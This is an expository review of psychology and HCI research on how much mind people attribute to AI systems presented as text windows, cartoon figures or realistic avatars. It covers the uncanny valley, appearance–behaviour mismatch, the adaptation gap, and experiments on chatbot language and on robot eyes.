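In a 2008 experiment, Epley and colleagues made some participants feel lonely by showing them a clip from *Cast Away*, a film about a man stranded alone on an island. These participants were then more likely to describe their pets as thoughtful, considerate or sympathetic. They saw more mind in their pets, and specifically the kind a lonely person would want nearby, as one would expect if people supply part of the mind they perceive.

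Xiao and colleagues' later result leaves the effect of chronic loneliness in doubt. Even if the effect is real, it does not clearly favor plain interfaces, because lonely users might respond especially strongly to a warm face. People become attached to text chatbots, but this does not show that they would be less attached to the same chatbot with a face.

*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies and identified four chatbot features that encouraged children to treat chatbots as human. One was non-human embodied design, which appeared in ten studies and included an emu, a penguin, a friendly tree, a lagoon and cartoon cats. When a chatbot went silent, some children said it was hungry, tired, scared or dead. Silence gives no details about a character, so the children must have imagined these explanations.

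Jayathilake and Ma conclude that coherent, responsive conversation may be enough to make children anthropomorphise a chatbot, whatever it looks like. That is reasonable as far as human appearance goes, but most of the examples have a lot of detail despite having little human likeness. One is an emu that speaks, moves and has a sense of humour. Because it has a species, a face and a personality, a child may have less to imagine about it than about an unnamed text window.

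Human-like personas appeared in 19 of the 35 studies, nearly twice as many as non-human designs. That count may only reflect what the designers chose to build, and it does not measure the strength of an effect. The review also does not estimate whether a child would see more mind in the emu than in a realistic human character with the same lines.

### The missing realistic version

Nearly all of this evidence is compatible with the view that human detail increases perceived mind. The triangles and ELIZA show how little people need before they start talking about wants and understanding. But neither study included a matched realistic version, so the evidence does not show that less detail yields more perceived mind. Heider and Simmel did not film actors making the same movements, and Weizenbaum did not give ELIZA a therapist's face. If they had, people might have seen a mind in both versions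 and more of one in the realistic version.

The two experiments that included a realistic version do not fill the gap. The partners in Bailenson and colleagues' study were people, and Stock and colleagues measured what users revealed, finding a small advantage for the human photograph. Kristine Nowak and Frank Biocca's 2003 finding that less humanlike avatars produced more social presence comes closer, but it is not about perceived mind.

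The claim that users perceive more mind in a less detailed interface also requires an explanation of why a detail that contradicts a user's picture would make her perceive less mind. If she has imagined an older man and then sees a young woman's face, she will probably just imagine a different person with thoughts and feelings. A detail should lower perceived mind only if it suggests that nobody is there, as a vacant stare or a late smile might.

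Researchers could test this by asking users to describe the listener they imagine behind a text window. Some users would then continue with text, while others would see a face that either fits their description or clashes with it, with both kinds of face animated equally well. If faces lower ratings of mind by contradicting what users imagined, the clashing face should be rated below text alone, even when its animation is excellent. If only badly animated faces lower the ratings, the cause is poor behavioural realism, and a plain interface has an advantage only over avatars that move badly.

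## The case that a mismatch between looks and behaviour decides

On this view, users form expectations of a system from how it looks, then judge it by whether its behaviour meets them. Suppose the lifelike avatar asks a user what worries her most about her interview, hears the answer, and then stares at her without blinking for two seconds. The pause would be unsettling, though few users would mind it in a text window. No level of realism is best in itself, because a photorealistic avatar can seem to have more of a mind than a cartoon if it moves and responds like a person, and less of one if it doesn't.

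The view has two versions. In the narrower one, a system puts people off only when it behaves less like a person than it looks. In the broader one, any mismatch puts people off, including a warm human voice on a crude metal robot. The versions differ on a text window that writes with great feeling. Its behaviour is more human than its looks, which should put people off only if the broader version is right.

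To support either version, researchers have to vary looks and behaviour independently and find that the effect of one depends on the other. Few of the best-known studies did this. Without such a test, a bad reaction to a more realistic face could be due to either the mismatch or the realism itself.

### Mori's uncanny valley

The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the uncanny valley in 1970. He drew a graph of how people's reaction to a thing changes as its human likeness increases. Translators first rendered his Japanese word for this reaction as "familiarity" and later as "affinity". Affinity rises from industrial robots to toy robots with heads and arms, plunges for things that look almost human, and climbs again for a healthy person. The plunge and recovery form the valley, which Mori expected movement to deepen.

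One of Mori's examples was a realistic artificial hand. Someone who mistakes it for a real one and shakes it is shocked to find it cold and limp. It would cause no such shock if it looked like a metal hook. This example fits the mismatch view well, but the graph as a whole can be explained without it. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022) traces the graph to Mori's own experience and conjecture. Researchers have since explained it in many other ways. Some think almost-human figures are unpleasant because people struggle to classify them as human or not. Others think the figures remind people of disease or death.

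A 2011 experiment by Wade Mitchell and colleagues supports the mismatch explanation more directly. They paired a robot and a human with either a synthetic or a human voice, and people found both eerier when the voice didn't match the speaker. Neither voice was eerie in itself, and the more human voice made the robot eerier, which favours the broader version of the view. But the experiment was about eeriness, not perceived mind.

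### Unease at a machine that seems to feel

People may find a humanlike robot creepy because they see a mind in it. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, argued that the unease comes from perceiving experience, the capacity to feel, rather than agency. People are used to machines that calculate and carry out plans, but they expect machines to feel nothing. A face that seems to show fear or pain conflicts with that expectation.

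In their first experiment, seeing the robot Kaspar's face made people rate it as more capable of feeling but not of planning. It also made them more uneasy, with an average of 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.32 for people who saw only the wiring at the back. People who attributed more feeling to the robot tended to be more uneasy, but ratings of agency did not predict unease. The effect was modest, and a correlation cannot show that perceived feeling caused the unease.

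In the second experiment, which showed no face, 45 people read about a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. It was described as simply very powerful, as able to plan ahead and control itself, or as able to feel hunger, fear and other emotions. Unease averaged 1.22 for the powerful computer, 1.36 for the one that could plan and 3.27 for the one that could feel. The third experiment found that people were also uneasy about a human who lacked feelings. Forty-four people saw a picture of a man with a description of his mental capacities. A man who could not feel pain, pleasure or fear made them more uneasy (2.88) than a normal man (1.88) or one who could not plan (1.98).

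The large effect in the supercomputer experiment shows that the idea of a feeling machine disturbs people, but not that a realistic face gives them that idea, because Gray and Wegner told participants what the computer could feel. A computer that gets hungry and frightened might also alarm people for practical reasons, such as what it might do in response.

Later work suggests that the unease depends on what people think a machine is for. *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine* (Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments in which people read descriptions of new robots. They found robots that could feel the eeriest, followed by robots that could plan, then robots that were mere tools. The effect was weaker when the robot was meant for nursing, perhaps because people find feelings more fitting in a carer.

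If Gray and Wegner are right, liking and mind attribution can move in opposite directions. A user who sees real distress in an avatar's face may like it less because she has started to think it has feelings. Another user may dislike it because its vacant eyes make it seem mindless. Both would call the avatar creepy, despite perceiving different amounts of mind in it. Researchers therefore can't tell much about perceived mind from an eeriness score alone. In the blood-pressure experiment, for example, even the eerier of the two faces raised perceived mind.

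### Whether people like very realistic figures less

Mara, Appel and Gnambs looked for Mori's curve in 49 studies, with 3,556 participants and 131 evaluations of robots. All the studies used the Godspeed scales, a questionnaire on which people rate a robot's human likeness and likeability, usually from 1 to 5. Using one questionnaire made the studies easier to compare.

Liking rose with human likeness at first, then flattened about three quarters of the way up the scale. Mara and colleagues did not find the drop that Mori predicted, but they could hardly have found it with these robots. The median robot scored 2.61 for human likeness, and scores above 3.5 were almost entirely missing. A third of the ratings were of one model, NAO, a small plastic robot that nobody would mistake for a person. Mori's idea is really about androids with silicone skin and eyelashes, which were nearly absent, so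 the result neither confirms nor refutes the uncanny valley.

Human likeness explained only about 5% of the variation in liking between samples. Robots that talked or made sounds were more likeable than mute ones, though people did not reliably rate them as more humanlike. Movement made robots seem more human but not more likeable, and it showed no sign of changing the shape of the curve. That last result is weak because only 19 of the ratings were of robots that stayed still.

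*A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) combined 247 results from 72 studies and found that reactions to uncanny figures were about one standard deviation worse, which is a large effect. It included computer-generated characters, blends of one image into another, and deliberately distorted faces, all of which Mara and colleagues excluded. The distorted faces produced the largest effect, at 1.46 standard deviations, but few companies would release an avatar with a distorted face, so that figure overstates the risk for a commercial product. The effect was still 0.99 in studies that varied how realistically a character was drawn, which is closer to the choice a designer makes.

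The two results are compatible if the valley lies in the range the robot studies did not reach. Photorealistic avatars may well fall within that range, though most physical robots do not.

Thaler, Schlögl and Groth (2021), in *Agent vs. Avatar*, tested six on-screen figures of the kind that might represent an AI. Four were animated characters from a European project on digital assistants. The other two were slightly more realistic, and a person controlled each through face tracking. The participants, 215 German-speaking adults, watched an eight-second video of each figure and rated it from 1 to 7.

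| Figure | Perceived humanness | Eeriness | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2.58 | 3.19 | 3.43 |
| Lena | 2.63 | 3.14 | 4.61 |
| Christian | 2.63 | 3.15 | 3.96 |
| Alice | 3.15 | 3.32 | 4.16 |
| Sophie (human-controlled) | 3.41 | 3.46 | 4.40 |
| Michael (human-controlled) | 3.44 | 3.67 | 4.07 |

The more realistic figures scored higher on both humanness and eeriness, and the two ratings correlated at 0.57. Eerier figures were not necessarily less attractive, since Sophie was the second eeriest and also the second most attractive. The differences in eeriness were small, and every figure's average eeriness rating was below the middle of the scale.

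Some of the correlation may come from the questionnaire. Its eeriness items included pairs like "boring" and "shocking", or "predictable" and "thrilling", so a livelier figure could score as eerier without disturbing anyone. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of looks, movement and a mismatch between them, because the two realistic figures differed from the others in both appearance and how they were controlled. If anything, a real person's facial movements should have reduced the mismatch. Thaler and colleagues did not ask whether the figures could think or feel.

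### A simple face that felt more present

Nowak and Biocca (2003), in *The Effect of the Agency and Anthropomorphism on users' Sense of Telepresence*, measured social presence and copresence, a sense of mutual connection with a partner, which are closer to perceived mind. In a virtual environment, people met a partner with a highly humanlike image, a less humanlike image or no image. The less humanlike image produced the most social presence and copresence. Nowak and Biocca concluded that the more humanlike image had raised expectations that the encounter did not meet.

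Nowak's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Anthropomorphism on Mental Models of Agents and Avatars* (2000), describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The 134 students believed they were meeting a possible teammate for an internet scavenger hunt. Some thought the partner was a student at another university and others thought it was a computer program, which made no reliable difference. They all heard the same recording of a woman reading a script. The humanlike image was a woman's face, and the simpler one was an abstract face with little more than eyes and a mouth.

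The dissertation concludes the opposite, that the abstract face produced the least copresence. The abstract face's average total on the main copresence scale was 33.5, compared with 38.8 for the woman's face and 38.4 for no image. But the questionnaire ran from 1 for "strongly agree" to 5 for "strongly disagree", so on items such as whether the partner was willing to listen, a low score means more copresence. The published article is therefore probably right, and the dissertation's interpretation of the scale is probably backwards.

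Even so, the experiment supports the mismatch view less than its usual reading suggests. The partner's behaviour was the same recording throughout, so the experiment did not test whether the woman's face would have done better with livelier behaviour. Unmet expectations are a plausible explanation, but other differences between the two faces could also have caused the result. Having no image was about as bad as having the realistic one, so a bare interface did not help either. Lee and Nass's stick figure did worse than plain text, so a crude image does not reliably help.

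Bailenson, Swinth and colleagues came closer to testing this view. They varied both the appearance and the behaviour of virtual humans, and found the least copresence when the two were badly mismatched. They warned that studying either one alone can lead to the wrong conclusion. However, the pattern varied with how they defined and measured copresence, and a low score does not necessarily mean that people saw less of a mind.

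### The adaptation gap

Takanori Komatsu and colleagues define the "adaptation gap" as the ability a user perceives in a system minus the ability she expected of it. A positive gap should improve her impression of the system, while a negative gap should leave her disappointed, even if the system performed quite well.

In an invented example, a user expects an assistant's ability to be 40 out of 100 when it appears as a pulsing circle and 80 when it appears as a lifelike woman. Both versions run the same software, and after ten minutes the user would rate either one at 60. The circle exceeds the user's expectation by 20 points and the woman falls short by 20, so the user is impressed by the circle and disappointed by the woman.

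Komatsu's idea is about ability, so predicting perceived mind from the gap requires a further assumption. Suppose the realistic face itself adds 10 points of perceived mind, and each point of shortfall removes one. At a performance of 60, the woman gains 10 points for her face and loses 20 for the shortfall, which puts her 10 points behind the circle. At 70 they are level. From 80 upwards there is no shortfall, and she is 10 points ahead. On these numbers, which interface is better depends on how well the system performs.

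The result changes if pleasant surprises count as much as disappointments. The user always expects 40 points less of the circle than of the woman, so the circle's gap is always 40 points better and it stays 30 points ahead. The plain interface would then be better however good the software is, which contradicts the mismatch view. The view therefore holds only if falling short of expectations matters more than exceeding them.

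Expectations also stay fixed in the example. But both gaps should shrink towards zero as the user gets to know the assistant, so the adaptation gap probably matters most in the first few meetings.

### What changes when the software can hold a conversation

A human face leads people to expect someone who can follow what they say, answer sensibly and take a hint. In 2003, almost any program with a face would have disappointed its users within a few sentences, but large language models can now often do all three. If earlier realistic avatars were penalised mainly for poor conversation, that penalty should have shrunk. The narrower version of the view then predicts that people will come to see as much mind in realistic avatars as in plain ones, and more if the face has an effect of its own.

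Old findings against realistic faces may therefore not apply to current systems. Plain interfaces have probably also lost the advantage of pleasantly surprising their users. Weizenbaum's users in the 1960s had little reason to expect conversation from a computer terminal, whereas people who use chatbots regularly expect fluent answers from a text window.

A face also sets expectations that good writing cannot meet. In spoken English, the average gap between speakers' turns is roughly a quarter of a second. In *Wait for It*, Arora, Lodha and Siddharth (2026) built a virtual-reality character called Alex, whose replies came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash after about two seconds. Eighteen people talked to Alex in a virtual café, where he played a childhood friend. During the delay he either did nothing, said something like "hmm", had a loading spinner above his head, or made a gesture such as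 tapping his fingers on the table.

The gestures made Alex seem more lifelike and socially present than the spinner did, and the spinner made him seem less human. The spinner accurately showed that the software was working, but Arora and colleagues think it also led users to treat Alex as a technical system instead of a companion. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had 18 participants, all young and most new to virtual reality. Alex also looked the same throughout, so the experiment does not show whether a delay harms a realistic character more than a plain one. It does suggest that designers can reduce a mismatch without a faster model by having the character act in a human way during the delay.

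The broader version of the view, that any mismatch is off-putting, leads to a different prediction about current systems. Language models should have made text windows more off-putting, because the words have become far more human while the window still looks like software. Gray and Wegner suggested in 2012 that a sophisticated chatbot that conveyed emotions might be unnerving even without a human appearance. Some users may well react that way, but others grow attached to text chatbots. Their attachment is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to feeling in machines, unless people accept feeling more readily in a companion than in a supercomputer.

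Some mismatches would remain even if the animation and timing were perfect. A realistic adult face suggests a person with a childhood, a home and a body that gets tired. If the user asks the lifelike woman how she coped with her first job interview, an honest answer is that she has never had one. That answer conflicts with her appearance, a problem that would not arise in a text window.

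## The case that language matters more than looks

On this view, an AI's replies provide most of the evidence that leads users to see a mind in it, and the picture beside the text adds little. A face can suggest that the AI is listening, but users judge from the reply whether it has understood them. If a woman who is dreading a job interview types that she froze in her last one, the chatbot might ask whether the questions unsettled her or the silences between them. A thoughtful friend might ask the same thing, and the question would be just as apt beside a photorealistic face, a cartoon fox or no picture at all.

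The moderate version of this view is that language matters more than appearance, and the bold version is that appearance makes no difference once a system converses well. Researchers can show that language has an effect by changing only a chatbot's words, but to show that it has a larger effect than appearance, they have to vary both.

### Why conversation suggests a mind

Until recently, only people could hold a fluent conversation. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* argues that language is one of the most direct signs of a mind because it probably evolved so that people could share what they know, think and feel. Even babies seem to infer agency from an ability to converse, according to several experiments the paper cites. In one, infants aged 12 to 13 months watched an actor talk to a box covered in brown fur, which looked like no familiar creature and answered in beeps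 that varied somewhat as speech does.

The beeps had no meaning, so the back-and-forth was the infants' only cue. Responsiveness and fluency are therefore separate cues. ELIZA was responsive but not very fluent, and a printed transcript can be fluent without responding to its reader. Large language models provide both cues. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which people attributed beliefs, intentions and goals most reliably to systems that produced language and responded to input, even when they agreed that the systems had no such states.

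Some people who attribute a mind to an AI mean it literally. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was conscious, and he sought a lawyer to represent its interests. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* reports that he released transcripts in which the model described itself as aware of its existence and sometimes happy or sad. Few if any experts agreed with him. His case shows that words alone can convince someone that an AI is conscious, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether a face would have convinced more people.

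### What people think ChatGPT can do and feel

In 2024, the psychologist Clara Colombatto and the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming published an early survey of 300 US residents about ChatGPT, which then had a mainly text interface. According to TrendWatching's *Study finds majority of people attribute consciousness to ChatGPT*, 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to it. People who used it more attributed more consciousness to it. Using ChatGPT may have persuaded them, or people already inclined to see a mind in it may have used it more.

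The 67% includes everyone who allowed even a slight possibility of consciousness. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* went well beyond this by reporting that most people believe language models have conscious experiences "just like humans".

Newer surveys found little belief that ChatGPT can feel. Participants in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) rated it about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. In Stone's *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (2025), 529 people rated ChatGPT lower on experience than everything else on the list except robots. These results do not contradict the earlier survey, because most people could allow a small chance that ChatGPT is conscious, which would count as attributing "some" consciousness to it but keep the average rating low. People may also find it easier to imagine a conscious program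 than one in pain.

The survey results differ more on agency. Stone's participants rated ChatGPT's thinking above that of infants and animals, though below that of adults. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, AI systems as a group scored between inanimate objects and ants on agency. The most likely explanation is that participants in the second survey rated planning and acting. A chatbot that solves hard problems but acts only when asked could score high on thinking and low on acting.

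Better conversation may also matter more than a voice. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* summarises earlier research in which people attributed more agency to language models such as ChatGPT than to simpler voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, even though Alexa speaks aloud and ChatGPT became famous as a text chatbot. The products differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

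Text alone may persuade people that a system can think but not that it can feel. If so, language could account for nearly all the thinking people perceive in a chatbot, while a face like the robot Kaspar's could still affect whether they believe it can suffer.

### What brief exposure changes

*Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) tested whether exposure to a chatbot changes how people see it, a question surveys cannot answer. In four experiments with systems including ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude, some participants read short examples of a chatbot's responses and others chatted with one in real time. Even brief exposure led people to attribute more agency to the chatbot and, in some cases, more experience, according to QOSHE's summary for general readers, *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026).

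Reading examples sometimes had a larger effect than chatting. According to the researchers, this was because many people who chatted asked plain factual questions, as they would with a search engine, whereas the chosen examples contained humour, creativity and unusual reasoning. This supports the idea that words matter, and what the chatbot wrote seems to have mattered more than whom it was answering. The result fits less well with the claim that a responsive partner matters, since the examples did not respond to their readers.

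Users' circumstances also affect how they interpret a system's words. Jacobs's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, found that lonelier people attributed more experience, but not more agency, to language models, and that the link depended on how much they had already used such systems. This fits the survey results: if the text gives little evidence of whether a system can feel, a user's wish for company has more influence on what they conclude.

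### Changing the description

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) published a better analysis of their companion-video experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They regrouped the 40 capacities by how participants' answers clustered, which moved "reasoning about things" and "doing computations" out of the emotional group and into a cognitive one. The averages below use the same 1-to-7 scale.

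| Capacities | Companion video | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised ratings for the first two groups by about half a point each and did not change the third. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues excluded the five capacities the video mentioned. But the "emotional" group also includes free will, intentions and holding beliefs, so the increase is not purely in perceived feeling.

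Nine months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the original capacities, and the companion video again raised the ratings. But none of the five "emotional" capacities they kept was an emotion, and the closest was being self-aware. The repeat is therefore stronger evidence that description affects perceived thought and intention than that it affects perceived feeling.

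In the second experiment, some participants first answered factual questions using prepared responses from a fictitious language model. Half the responses were wrong and half contradicted themselves. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who used these responses gave lower cognitive ratings (5.41) than those who did not (5.83). A similar drop appeared after the video presenting language models as tools, but it was not reliable across the whole sample. Poor answers may weaken the impression of a mind that a flattering description creates.

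Describing a system in human terms does not always change how people rate it. In Stone's survey, news stories using human or computational metaphors made no difference to the ratings. Chen and colleagues' video may have had more effect because it explicitly presented language models as companions. In both studies, the words were about the chatbot rather than from it, so even the video's effect is weak evidence that a chatbot's own conversation shapes perceived mind.

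### Changing what the chatbot writes

In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) varied the few lines of "thinking" that many chatbots now display before they answer. They had 234 American adults write to a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and about a recent situation that had upset them. Before the advice appeared, one group saw a five-second note about the chatbot's aim to be empathetic and non-judgemental, a second saw a note about its aim to give expert, well-grounded guidance, and a third saw no note. The same model, with the same instructions, generated the advice for all three groups.

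Participants then rated the chatbot's emotional responsiveness from 0 to 100, on questions such as whether it showed interest in them and expressed emotions. The average was 49 with the emotional note, 39 with the expert note and 35 with none. The emotional note also made the chatbot seem warmer than it did with no note (4.71 against 4.01 out of 7), but competence ratings did not reliably differ.

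People who saw the expert note waited the same five seconds, so the ten-point gap between the two notes must come from their wording, not from the wait making the chatbot seem considerate. The gap was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). One participant said the pause made the conversation feel "more real and human". A few first-person sentences in a text window may have an effect similar to Alex's finger tapping in Arora and colleagues' virtual café.

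Other participants found the emotional notes fake or patronising. A survey described in *AI models as consciousness attributors* found a similar split. Self-reflection and emotional expression in a model's dialogue had more effect than apparent knowledge on how conscious the model seemed, but the same cue made it seem more conscious to some respondents and less conscious to others.

Cox and colleagues did not ask whether the chatbot had a mind. The statement "the chatbot expressed emotions" could simply describe the chatbot's wording, just as a person can call a condolence card warm without thinking that the card feels anything.

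Other features of language may matter more than fluency. Cochinescu (2026), in *Perceived AGI*, argues that capable chatbots still seem flat because they usually speak only when spoken to and answer at a nearly constant pace. To fix this, systems would show continuity between conversations, admit doubt, keep a consistent character and favour the particular user. On this view, a text chatbot that asked a user the next morning how an interview had gone would seem more like a person than a beautifully animated face that waited for a prompt. Cochinescu offers these as predictions to test, and acknowledges that self-motivated action did not make virtual characters more believable in an earlier study.

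### Eyes against first-person speech

Two experiments on advertising varied looks and language separately. Li (2021), in *Clarifying the Effects of Anthropomorphism on Consumer Behaviour*, showed 401 people an advertisement for a steam iron. The iron either had eyes or did not, and the text referred to it as either "I" or "it". Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the iron had intentions, consciousness, emotions and other signs of a mind.

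First-person text raised the average from 1.63 to 2.77. Eyes made no reliable difference (2.25 with, 2.15 without). To check that the eyes were noticeable, Li tested another 172 people, and those who saw the version with eyes were much more likely to see a face.

The second experiment used a health poster about the digestive system and had 400 participants. This time Li also asked them whether the digestive system looked like a person.

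| Change to the poster | Increase in perceived mind | Increase in looking like a person |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a face | 0.36 | 1.42 |
| First-person text | 1.17 | 0.06 (not reliable) |

The face mostly made the digestive system look human, while the first-person text mostly made it seem to have a mind. Li then found the same division in a meta-analysis of 108 results from 15,604 participants. This is the best support for the moderate version of the view. It is also a reason to be careful with questionnaires that mix the two judgments, because a realistic avatar could score higher on them just by looking like a person.

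But with first-person text, the digestive system averaged 4.70 for perceived mind, above the middle of the scale, and hardly anyone can believe that their gut has intentions. Participants were probably rating how the poster portrayed it. People rating a chatbot may do the same, though the chatbot's portrayal is less obviously false.

The large effect of language also came from comparing "I" with "it". Text chatbots and lifelike avatars both normally say "I", so a comparison between them wouldn't include this difference. The effect of the face is more relevant there. Adding a face raised scores by 0.10 points for the iron and 0.36 for the digestive system. The increase for the digestive system was small but statistically reliable, and it was about the same whether or not the digestive system spoke in the first person. This counts against the bold version of the claim, under which a face should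 add nothing once the language is there.

Eun Go and S. Shyam Sundar's 2019 experiment tested something closer to a real chatbot. They had 141 people consult an online chat agent about buying a digital camera, and varied how human its picture looked, whether it was labelled a chatbot or a person, and how closely its messages followed from what the customer had said. They concluded that highly responsive messages compensated for a picture with few human features, so good replies could make up for the plainness of a text window. The finding also implies that the picture mattered when the replies were poor. The experiment measured impressions such as social presence rather than perceived mind.

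### One future self as text, voice and avatar

*Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a language-model system that lets users talk to a simulation of themselves 30 years older. Participants described their lives and hopes and uploaded a photograph. The system aged the face, and Anthropic's Claude 4 invented memories for the older self and conducted the conversation, which lasted about seven to ten minutes.

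The 92 participants formed four groups of 23. One group typed to the older self, another talked to a version that spoke in a clone of the participant's own voice, and a third talked to an animated avatar with the same kind of voice. The control group talked to a generic voice chatbot. The main outcome was future self-continuity, the sense of connection to the person one will become. The researchers also measured how vividly people could picture that person, and how realistic the interaction seemed.

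| Version | Self-continuity, compared with control | Vividness, compared with control | Perceived realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | +0.60 | +0.86 | 5.71 |
| Voice | +0.76 | +0.88 | 5.55 |
| Avatar | +0.74 | +1.08 | 5.41 |

All three versions did better than the control on self-continuity and vividness, and they did not differ significantly from one another. The text version had the highest average for realism. It did about as well as an animated interface without needing animation, as we would expect if language matters more than looks.

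However, the experiment had only 23 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The text and voice versions also both showed the aged portrait, so Albrecht and colleagues compared a still face with a moving one and cannot say what would happen with no face. They also did not report whether participants thought the older self had a mind, which is different from feeling closer to one's own future.

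The researchers conclude that the quality of the conversation matters more than its format. People who found the conversation more persuasive tended to gain more self-continuity (a correlation of 0.39), but they may have found it persuasive because it had already moved them. Claude 4 also scored about 41% higher than the older ChatGPT-3.5. That comparison used five simulated participants, and another language model did the scoring, so it is weak evidence of how people would respond.

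### What this leaves for appearance

Suppose good conversation adds 40 points to a chatbot's perceived mind and a lifelike face adds 10. Language is then four times as important. But if a text window and an avatar run the same model, both get the 40 points, and only the face makes a difference between them. So even if the moderate version of the view is true, it doesn't settle whether people see more mind in plain interfaces or realistic ones. Only the bold version predicts that they will see the same amount in both.

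The four-to-one ratio would also depend on which changes the researchers compared. Replacing "it" with "I" presents an object as a speaker, which is a bigger change than drawing eyes on an iron. A lifelike moving face might have a larger effect than a slightly warmer reply.

The surveys and the experiments on exposure, companion videos and visible thinking did not vary appearance, so they offer no evidence that it is unimportant. Some research on robots suggests that it matters. *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people were far more likely to see a highly realistic robot as capable of independent action and emotion if it had eyes. Adding a face to a chatbot may have a smaller effect, because a realistic head without eyes looks incomplete and a text window does not.

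The quality of the conversation might also change how much the face matters. If fluent replies have already convinced a user that the system thinks, a face can add little, as Go and Sundar's result suggests. Or a good conversation might make the face more convincing, because an intelligent remark and an attentive look support each other. To find out, researchers could assign people to a capable or a clumsy model, shown as either a text window or a realistic avatar, and ask them separately whether the system seems to think and whether it seems to feel.

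Such an experiment would also have to account for how the interface can change the conversation itself. In the future-self study, reflections on life and the future made up 19% of the messages in the text version, 26% in the voice version and 31% in the avatar version. Typed conversations focused more on careers. Most of the difference may come from speaking instead of typing, since the voice and avatar versions were fairly close. If people ask a speaking avatar about the meaning of life and a text window about their savings, the same model will give the avatar's users more personal answers, and they may see more mind in it because of those answers.

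## Direct comparisons of plain and realistic interfaces on perceived mind

The four views predict different results when the same system appears as a lifelike woman, a cartoon fox and a text window. If human detail makes people see more mind, they should rate the woman highest and the text window lowest. If users imagine most of the mind they perceive, the order should be reversed. If mismatches between appearance and behavior reduce perceived mind, the woman should rate highest only when she moves and answers like a person. If only language matters, all three should be rated the same.

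To test these predictions, researchers need to change a system's appearance and little else, then ask people about its mind. They have run several such experiments with robots and made similar comparisons of avatars in virtual worlds, but they have done little of this with chatbots.

### Robots with more or less of a face

Jari Hietanen, Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster changed only the eyes. As Dolan describes, they used an image generator to make 48 realistic pictures of humanoid robots, showing each robot with and without eyes. Two hundred adults each saw 24 pictures and answered four questions about every robot on a scale from 1 to 9, such as whether it could act with self-control or feel fear. They rated the robots with eyes higher for both agency and experience. The difference was larger for childlike robots than for adult-looking ones.

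Another 100 people did a timed sorting task, which measures how readily people pair one thing with another. They paired eyes more readily with words such as "autonomous" and "emotional". Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot's mind* (2025) presents this as evidence that eyes affect people at an early, preconscious stage. That may be right, but people could also associate eyes with feeling because nearly every animal they know has eyes, without believing that this robot feels anything.

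In the first experiment, robots with a face on a screen got slightly higher ratings than robots with a physical, humanoid face, which does not fit a steady rise in ratings with human-likeness. The researchers suspect that people associate screens with advanced computers.

In *Wall-E vs. Terminator*, which covers a much wider range of designs, 300 people rated the 251 robots in a research database. They saw more agency than experience in the robots, and more of both in the more humanlike ones, but neither rose steadily with human-likeness. Perceived experience levelled off at medium human-likeness. Perceived agency dipped at around 75% human-likeness, a pattern similar to the uncanny valley. Surface details helped explain ratings of experience but not of agency, which fits the idea that people find it easier to imagine feeling in something that seems to have skin.

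Martini and colleagues' blended faces produced a different curve, flat at the mechanical end and steep from about a quarter or half human onwards. Their study blended a few heads in small steps, while the other compared hundreds of finished robots, many with bodies. Those robots also differed in size, build and apparent purpose, so if only a few were near 75% human-likeness, one or two odd designs could have produced the dip in agency.

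The same problem is worse in comparisons between whole products. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* describes earlier research in which the humanlike robots Sophia and Atlas got the highest ratings, and the Roomba vacuum cleaner and a telepresence robot called Beam got the lowest. People thought all four machines had less agency than a frog. Sophia differs from a vacuum cleaner in almost every way, so the comparison doesn't show how much her face contributed to her rating.

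### Avatars in virtual worlds

In *Human nature in a virtual world*, Mazerant-Dubois, van Berlo and colleagues (2025) had 213 participants create 417 avatars and rate them for agency and experience. The researchers then sorted the avatars into types, such as human, robot, animal and fantasy figures, and coded how closely each one's anatomy resembled a person's. They counted sensory features, such as eyes and skin, separately from motor features, such as limbs.

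Human and robot avatars scored equally high on agency, the perceived ability to plan and act, and higher than the other kinds. Human, animal and fantasy avatars had similar scores for experience, the perceived ability to feel. Sensory features were more strongly associated with both dimensions than motor features were. The researchers suggest that this is because a face both signals that a character can do things, such as speak, and shows emotion.

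The same may not be true of chatbots, because avatars in virtual worlds represent real people. If it is, a chatbot with a robot icon might seem as able to plan as one with a human portrait, and one with a cartoon fox as able to feel. The participants were also rating characters they had made themselves. Someone who wanted a sensitive character may have given it large eyes for that reason, in which case the eyes did not cause the high rating.

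In *Mind Perception of Avatars*, Mazerant, Schouten and colleagues (2025), from the same research group, also held focus groups with 49 communication students in Rotterdam. They first taught the students what agency and experience mean, then told each student to design two avatars with a particular combination, such as high agency and low experience. In six groups, the students placed printouts of the 98 avatars on a chart and explained their choices. They generally placed realistic human figures high on both dimensions and robots low on both.

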